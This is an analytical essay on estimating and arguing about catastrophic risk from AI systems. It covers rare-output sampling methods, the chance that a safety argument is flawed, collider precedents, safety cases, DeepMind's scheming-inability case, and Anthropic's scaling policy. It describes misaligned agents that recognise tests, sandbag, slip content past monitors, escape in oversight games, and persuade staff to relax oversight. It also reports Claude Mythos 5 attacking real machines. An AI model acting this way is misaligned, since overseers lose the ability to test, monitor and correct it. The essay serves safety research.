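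*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The method steers a search towards harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true chance of harm on that prompt is at least this total, but it can be higher because the search covers only a tiny part of the possible answers.

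Angell and colleagues estimate the probability itself, using *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity, sample answers from it, and then correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each instance of that answer counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

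A twentyfold reduction is substantial, but it would only cut three billion test conversations to 150 million. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. When the researchers had another model rephrase each request in 25 harmless ways, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4 about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The method also relies on a judge model to recognise harm, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned system could do harm that the judge would miss.

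### Estimating risk from the inside

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophic action that requires 20 internal features to be active at once, when each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

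The approach is especially appealing for detecting misaligned agents. An agent that hides its goals during testing has to recognise tests, and it will presumably sometimes mistake a test for real use. An aligned system would almost never produce a catastrophic plan by accident, because such plans are complicated. So even a crude estimate of the probability of such a plan could distinguish the two, if the method works for probabilities far too small for testers to observe a failure.

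As with the Scientist AI, the tiny figure depends on the features switching on independently. If one cause switched on all 20 features together, the chance could be close to 1%. The approach also needs a program that recognises catastrophic actions, and the Center says it doesn't yet know how to build one.

Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a given word fragment would be the top choice of language models with one, two and four layers on random text. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

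One method records the network's internal state on each run, splits it into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 observations into four billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and examined how each method errs. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest events and so estimated their probability as zero. The mix-and-match method overestimated, especially for the rarest events, apparently because the two parts aren't really independent. Their own method approaches the event in stages, much as one could estimate a one-in-a-billion chance as nine successive one-in-ten chances. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth but varied more, and some were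 far too low. For a safety decision, the method that overestimates may be the better choice, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed catastrophe.

The most striking result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Center, describes a method for simple networks with random weights. The method calculates how the statistics of the internal activity change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%, while ordinary sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing zero.

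These formulas work only on untrained networks. They don't capture the structure that training puts into the weights, so developers can't use them to find out what training produced. The researchers list trained networks as an open problem.

### Extrapolating from the worst results

Jones and colleagues use a more practical method. They measure the probability that each test query leads to harm, not just whether it does. On a suitable scale, the danger of the worst query rises roughly in a straight line as the number of queries grows, so they fit a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it. A test of 1,000 queries can then help predict how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 would be.

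They tested this on Claude models, with queries about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from a simpler method based on average behaviour. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and the errors were smaller. Such answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

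The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. At that ratio, a test of a million queries could forecast failures over a billion, which is one day of use for the product described above. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend further, but nobody can check that before release. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten is accurate enough for deciding which weakness to fix first, but it is a poor basis for claiming that a risk is below one in a million.

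### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want a public authority to set a numerical limit on risk. They propose that engineers check whether a system meets the limit by testing the system without access to its internals. A system that passed would get a certificate for a stated range of conditions.

The test makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to these scores, rescaling them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. This gives an estimate even if no failure occurred. On networks of 300 neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates were within 1% of the true probability.

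Such a certificate would be limited evidence about a catastrophe, for several reasons. The scores don't always follow a bell curve, and the fit is hardest to check in the extreme tail, where the rare failures are. To cover a whole category of inputs, the method averages over a random sample and bounds the error with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. Getting the average to within one in a million at 95% confidence would then take about 1.8 trillion inputs. Levy and Perl also restrict the certificate to random faults and exclude deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for their case study, an automatic braking system, but a misaligned agent's harmful actions would not be random faults.

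The error rates certified for language models are still far above the rates that matter here. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) certified a 72-billion-parameter model for picking out names in text at an error rate of up to 25%.

### When tests don't resemble use

All these methods assume that the tests resemble the situations the system will meet. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that their test queries and the later real ones come from the same source. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the "transport assumption" and stress that the test does not check it.

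The severe hacking incidents described earlier made up about one in 120 million of the transcripts that Anthropic searched, yet Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in about a fifth of its runs in the British exercise. The two counts may not cover equally severe failures, but the rate measured over one mix of situations did not predict the rate in another.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* uses a distinction from oil refining between evident failures, like a flat tyre, and hidden ones, like a flat spare. Training a model until it passes the tests may remove the fault or only teach the model to hide it. Either way, those tests are no longer a fair sample of what the model will face.

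More testing helps against some misaligned agents. The Alignment Research Center describes one that does harm at random, with a small constant probability. Suppose that probability is one in 10 million per conversation. The agent would have a 90% chance of passing a million tests, and in a billion real conversations it would do harm about 100 times. But 30 million tests would have a 95% chance of catching it, as the 3/*n* rule implies.

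Tests are less informative about an agent that misbehaves only when it could succeed. Suppose the drug designer behaves well until it controls a laboratory that nobody supervises. A million clean conversations without such a laboratory bound how often it does harm without one, but even a billion would not bound how often it does harm once it has one. The developer could simulate the laboratory, but an agent that can tell a simulation from the real thing, as some current models partly can, has nothing to gain from misbehaving there. Replaying real conversations has the same weakness.

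Even with a perfect method for reading risk from a model's internals, testers would need to know which inputs to consider. The Center gives the example of an agent that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve one day. Testers can't produce the solution, so they can't test what the agent does when it appears. The Center hopes to build estimates that use everything the agent knows about the inputs it will meet, but has no method for doing so yet.

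## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Testing can't show that the chance of a catastrophe is below about one in a million, so a developer that needs to show a lower chance has to argue for it, perhaps from a theory of how training works or from a mathematical bound. An argument can produce an arbitrarily small number, but that number is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is right, and the argument may be wrong.

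### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X given A). Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its readers see a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe is then

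0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the report had said one in a trillion.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X given not A). A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this term is roughly the risk people would assume if they had never seen the argument. For an AI system, it may not be small. Suppose X is the event that the drug designer from the earlier sections is a misaligned agent, so P(X) is *p*. The company has an argument that puts *p* at one in a million. The company estimates a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 10% chance that the system is a misaligned agent. Then *p* is about one in 1,000, which is a hundred times the company's limit of one in 100,000 from an earlier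 example. To meet that limit, the company would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to about one in 11,000. The Scientist AI's safety theorem has the same weakness, because its bound holds only if its assumptions fit the real training run.

### How often arguments fail

Retractions give a rough idea of how common serious flaws are in published papers. Journals retract about six in 100,000 biomedical papers. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even this higher rate is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

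An argument can go wrong in its calculations, its model or its theory. Simple calculations often fail, even when people have good reason to be careful. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the times they give a drug. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard library went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessments.

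A model can leave out something important even when the theory behind it is adequate. Theories fail less often, but their errors can be much larger. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody knew at the time about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth.

The drug company could make all three kinds of mistake. Its statisticians could miscount the audit results. Its tests could leave out the automated laboratory that a customer later connects to the system. Its researchers could also be wrong about how training produces goals. That mistake seems the most likely to go unnoticed, because there is no established theory to check their views against.

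### Two calculations about bombs

Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton said he had approved the test after calculating the odds of this at "slightly less" than one in three million, according to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give the figure as below three in 100,000, which is 90 times higher.

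In 1946, physicists studied whether a thermonuclear bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air, and correctly concluded that it would not. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) contrasts this with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the United States expected a thermonuclear explosion of 6 megatons and got one of 15. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would not react, but it supplied most of the extra energy. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

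The theory behind Castle Bravo was adequate, and its designers were outstanding physicists who knew the stakes were high, but their model of the blast left out a reaction. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere may have been more careful, since their question was whether the world could end. Even so, it would have been hard to tell in advance which of the two calculations contained the mistake.

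### Particle colliders

The most thorough debate so far about a tiny calculated risk of destroying the Earth was over particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential version of this argument gave an upper limit on the risk of two in a billion per year of operation.

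That argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original, at under one in a trillion per year, but the collider had already run for five years on the basis of a faulty safety report.

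The arguments about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, changed more often. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces the dispute over whether the collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

| Year | What physicists concluded |
| --- | --- |
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole |
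| 2001 | Two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might |
| 2003 | A CERN report said any black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation |
| 2004 | A pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned it |
| 2008 | A new paper argued that the collider would be safe even if black holes didn't evaporate |

CERN's conclusion stayed the same while its reasons changed, and Johnson suspects that the researchers were working towards a fixed answer. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on one of the reviews, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" because he thought the cosmic-ray argument answered every new worry. His remark may therefore reflect great confidence in that one argument rather than a bias towards a fixed answer.

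Johnson also points out that disinterested experts were scarce. All five members of the group that CERN set up to assess the risk worked in its theory division. Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and experiments at the collider might have provided the first confirmation of it. AI developers are in a similar position. The people who know most about a new model work for the company that wants to release it, and nobody can observe how the model behaves with real power before it has that power.

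Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a catastrophe would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of catastrophe had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the report. CERN still started the collider in 2008, and physicists later used it to discover the Higgs boson.

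### Whether the formula proves too much

Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall any further. A small chance of error barely changes a moderate estimate in either direction. For example, it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to do it, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel. Advanced AI is different, because researchers have described in some detail how a misaligned agent could cause a catastrophe. Not releasing advanced AI has drawbacks too, but they are mostly of another kind.

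The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take reported risks at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk then becomes

0.9 × 0.000000001 + 0.1 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

The weak point is that the inputs are guesses. A reader who put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a million, instead of one in 1,000, would get about two in a billion. Anyone defending a very low estimate therefore has to explain why the risk would be low even if the main argument failed.

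### The Compton constant

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of disaster, as Compton said he had done. He and his students proposed the term "Compton constant" for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. His own estimate was 90%. He hoped that a figure calculated by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

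Tegmark, Engels and colleagues studied whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tried to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 91% of the time. They calculated the chance of successfully supervising a system 400 points stronger than the first trusted model. Supervision can happen in stages, with each model checking a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next supervisor, but every stage has to succeed.

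| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, where a judge decides which of two models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, where one model hides a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames, where an AI tries to escape from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Tegmark's 90% resembles the failure rates in the last three games, but the games are very different from a real loss of control. In Wargames, the players only describe their plans, and another model decides what happens. In Backdoor Code, the smarter models won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they were better at hiding them from the Guard. Debate may be too favourable, since it assumes two advanced models would argue honestly against each other and not collude.

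The formula applies to alarming numbers as well as reassuring ones. Suppose Tegmark's argument has an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 10% if it isn't. The probability of losing control is then

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%.

If there is a 90% chance that the argument is worthless, and no risk if it is, the overall risk is still 9%. To get the risk below one in a million, a critic would have to be about 99.9999% sure that the argument is wrong. Doubt about the argument can therefore lower Tegmark's estimate a good deal and still leave the risk far above what other industries tolerate.

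A calculation by several companies would be useful mainly because it would force them to write down their assumptions. If they all used the same theory of training, their agreement on a number would be little evidence that it was right.

### How engineers build a safety case

A safety case is meant to expose such assumptions. Engineers define the system and where people will use it, then list the hazards, or possible sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can and reduce the risk from the rest. They then record the remaining risk, called the *residual risk*, and someone with the authority to accept it must do so.

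A safety case connects a claim at the top to evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues sketch one for an advanced AI system, with the top claim that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that claim are two hazardous events, one of which is the model only pretending to be aligned. The case has to show how the developer controls each event during development, at release and afterwards. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in the same standard notation.

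A safety argument should explain why its evidence supports its claim. The drug company might claim that its system has no goals, and cite unchanged rankings in the compound test described earlier. It would also have to argue that the rankings support the claim, and that argument may have a *defeater*, a reason to doubt it, such as the possibility that the system recognised the test.

The company can respond to a defeater, a reason to doubt the safety argument, with new evidence or by narrowing the claim. It can also leave the doubt unresolved as a residual risk, but then it has to estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, requires developers to explain why the claim holds, examine the doubts about it, and assess the doubts that remain. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible remaining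 doubt could change the conclusion. Putting a number on confidence makes little sense until the logic holds and the company has answered the doubts.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

One of the clearest public safety cases for an AI system is Google DeepMind's, which Mary Phuong and colleagues published in 2025. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to *scheme*, or cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Their top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, so the case concerns *q* rather than *p*, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model is aligned, which would be harder.

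The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both "top human-level" stealth and at least basic *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as shown by five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining a DeepMind safety case and reported their findings in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument, setting it out clearly and listing many of the objections that could defeat it. They judged the case by the standard for a release decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research.

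DeepMind didn't define several basic terms. It didn't say how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of about $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain software that billions of people use.

The first part of the argument assumes that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers respond with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460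 million. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, but the CrowdStrike accident alone refutes the assumption.

A model might also do harm without much situational awareness. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, published in April 2026, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox that mistakenly has internet access. A similar mistake led to the hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed three months later, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real machines while calling the internet a simulation. The damage was far from severe, but the incidents show that a model can do harm even when it seems confused about its situation.

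### How much the tests confirm

The reviewers judged the second part by asking whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They didn't use numbers, because the inputs would have been too subjective. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

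Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence for DeepMind's safety argument. In one, the model had to tamper with something and hide that it had, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past an automated monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. Failure on a third test could have come from bad planning as easily as from a lack of stealth. The other two tests were, if anything, weak evidence against the argument. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

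Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without editing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. Suppose an assessor starts out 80% sure that the model lacks situational awareness, and that the model is twice as likely to fail each test if that is true. Eleven independent failures would cut the assessor's doubt from 20% to about one in 8,000, but three would cut it only to 3%.

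Even the 3% figure depends on the assumption that the model was trying to pass the tests. A model that deliberately does badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, would fail all eleven for the same reason. DeepMind listed sandbagging among the reasons its own argument might be wrong but did not rule it out. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself, but a product may give it memory, tools and information about its surroundings that partly make up for what it lacks.

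The case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months. During that time, DeepMind would be trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers want both. The reviewers would have liked the case to state what evidence would invalidate it.

The reviewers also objected to the argument's either-or form. DeepMind argues that the model lacks either stealth or awareness, and that lacking one is enough for safety. The reviewers recommend showing that it lacks both, since a prompt could supply the awareness, and a model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The claim that a system is either not an agent or an aligned one has the same form, so a developer who relies on it should also try to support both halves.

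The reviewers were looking for faults, and one of them had helped invent the method they used. But DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the doubts they listed. It still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate how much risk those doubts left.

### When a second argument helps

A second argument can greatly reduce the chance of a flaw that matters, as long as it doesn't tend to fail when the first does. As with the company's two claims about its system, a mistake shared by both arguments can undo most of the gain. But if two unrelated arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, both will fail only one time in 10,000, close to the one in 11,000 that the drug company needed.

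The 2008 paper on the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of a safety argument that doesn't depend on a single theory. It argues that any black holes the collider made would decay. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were stable and neutral, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or black holes like them made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Those stars would remain good evidence even if the theory of Hawking radiation, which predicts the decay, were wrong.

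Repeating a check is less useful. A magnet for the same collider broke apart during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, which built the magnet, as "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had also missed the mistake. If each review had independently had a 10% chance of missing it, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times, so it is more likely that the reviewers shared a blind spot.

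Suppose the drug company bases one safety argument on its audits and another on the monitors that will watch the system in use. Both assume that the system can't tell when somebody is watching. If the audits fail because the system can tell, the monitors will probably fail too. The company could use the training records to argue that nothing in training rewarded the system for getting its proposals adopted, and that argument would not depend on the same assumption. A rule that chemists must make every compound by hand would not depend on it either.

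AI systems can also link safety arguments that used to be independent. The external reviewers warn that if a company's models write the monitoring software and help to design the tests, one misaligned model could weaken both. People outside the company can help to remove such links. Ord and colleagues recommend that others repeat the calculations independently, and that one team argue that there is a danger while another makes a neutral assessment, with several rounds of mutual criticism.

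### What safety engineers object to

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following the practice it refers to. Researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's long record in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record comes from a method that begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, so it can't be used to justify a document written just before release.

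Critics find errors in how safety cases are constructed. One published example gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. Another proposal would use a separate safety case for the first stage of training, although decisions made then affect every later stage. Critics also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

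AI researchers have several answers. One influential framework deliberately covers only release decisions, but is presented as adaptable to decisions about continuing a training run. Later work discusses training and risk assessment in more detail, though Feakins and colleagues still find the discussion too brief. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research critic of current models, doubts the whole approach, arguing that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think he has rediscovered the old complaint about paper safety, and that a proper safety case would consist largely of collecting evidence about risks.

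Another answer is that AI is too new for the engineers' methods. Feakins and colleagues partly accept this. They doubt that formal proofs will work for large neural networks, and note that multiplying probability by severity does not work for extinction, because even a negligible chance seems to give an infinite risk. The novelty of AI does weaken evidence about design, because nobody knows exactly which training decisions produce an agent, whereas an aircraft engineer knows what a thicker wing spar does. That evidence is still worth including, because a case that rests on tests alone can fail completely if the model recognises the tests, and the developer could still learn something from training records.

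A newer worry is that a safety case may no longer be evidence that anybody understands the system. Writing one used to require understanding, but a language model can now produce a coherent case in an afternoon, and release schedules leave little time to question it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a release should have to show that they understand the argument, the system and the decision. They would explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it, and would also list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues worked out such tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, but they have not yet tried them on a real decision-maker.

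## What developers and governments require before release

A developer that has written a safety argument still needs a rule for deciding whether the argument is good enough. At the end of 2026, the leading companies' rules call for strong arguments, internal reviews and, increasingly, outside assessors. Governments mostly require companies to publish their own rules and follow them. Neither companies nor governments have settled on a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe for a release.

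### What a model can do and how likely harm is

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of threshold. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. A *risk threshold* limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A company might decide that a release must not raise the chance of a biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

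Testers can measure an ability far more easily than the probability of a catastrophe, so companies mostly use capability thresholds. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds:

1. Decide how much risk is tolerable.
2. Map the ways in which a system could cause the harm.
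3. Find the ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back under it.

Suppose the drug company from the earlier sections tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. It estimates that a version of its AI system able to run a laboratory for weeks without supervision would have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one. That ability becomes a capability threshold, and the safeguards attached to it have to cut the risk a hundredfold. When a new version is ready, the company checks its abilities and safeguards instead of estimating the risk from scratch.

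Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds would bring companies' decisions closer to what society wants and make it harder for a company to decide after the fact that its risk was acceptable. They also see serious problems, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and whoever sets it has to weigh harms against benefits. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and they consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set them.

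This method still relies on guesswork, because its third step needs the same unreliable estimates, but it makes the guesses visible before a launch date depends on them. A company that sets only a capability threshold has also judged how much risk is acceptable, but outsiders can't see what it decided.

### What Anthropic has to show

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. One of its capability thresholds, for misaligned AI, applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of independent action and subterfuge to make sabotage plausible.

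A developer with such a system "should make a strong argument" that it will not commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. The policy doesn't specify how strong the argument must be or what increase counts as substantial. Evidence that the system lacks the necessary abilities may be enough at first. Later, the developer will probably also need internal monitoring, limits on what the system can access, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and says reviewers should then consider whether the systems have manipulated it.

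Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months rather than with every release. The report covers its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk than those it has already reported on. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model. Staff could therefore be using such a model for weeks before outsiders read about its risks.

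The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' systems would pose anyway.

### The end of the unilateral promise to pause

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to holding back models until it had safeguards that kept their risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by MIRI but representing only the views of Collman, Rogero and Brewer, pointed out that by March 2025 Anthropic had already dropped a promise to plan its finances for a pause. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the commitment to hold back models regardless of what its competitors did.

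Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it lists the "strong argument" standard as one of the recommendations. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for misalignment but does not guarantee it.

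Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in two situations. It defines these as models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have contributed to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy leaves the decision open in the more likely case that several companies are close in capability and some are careless.

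In the stopping rule example described earlier, a rival about to launch a system with a 20% risk raised the tolerated risk from 0.03% to 12.5%, which shows how much this reasoning can justify. The result depended on estimates of how fast and how dangerous the rival was. If Anthropic relies on its competitors' risks to justify going ahead, its policy requires it to analyze those competitors but not to give figures. Every other company could make the same argument about Anthropic.

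The blogger thezvi, who follows the industry closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a public statement with more than 1,000 signatories that criticises Anthropic's risk-taking. It appeared in November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion.

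Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This weakens the charge that the revised policy was a plan to release everything. But Anthropic paused by choice, not because the policy required it, so outsiders can't use the policy to predict when the pause will end.

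A developer that pauses general release can still use the model internally, so the risks of internal use described earlier remain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an unreleased model more powerful than its best public one and was not slowing development broadly.

### What "low" commits a company to

Anthropic describes the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same words. Its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models.

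In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" after the hacking incidents described earlier. The company thought its arguments still supported "very low" but assessed the risk as "only low due to increased uncertainty", as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Raising the rating is a sensible response to the possibility that an argument is wrong, but without numbers nobody can tell how large the adjustment was.

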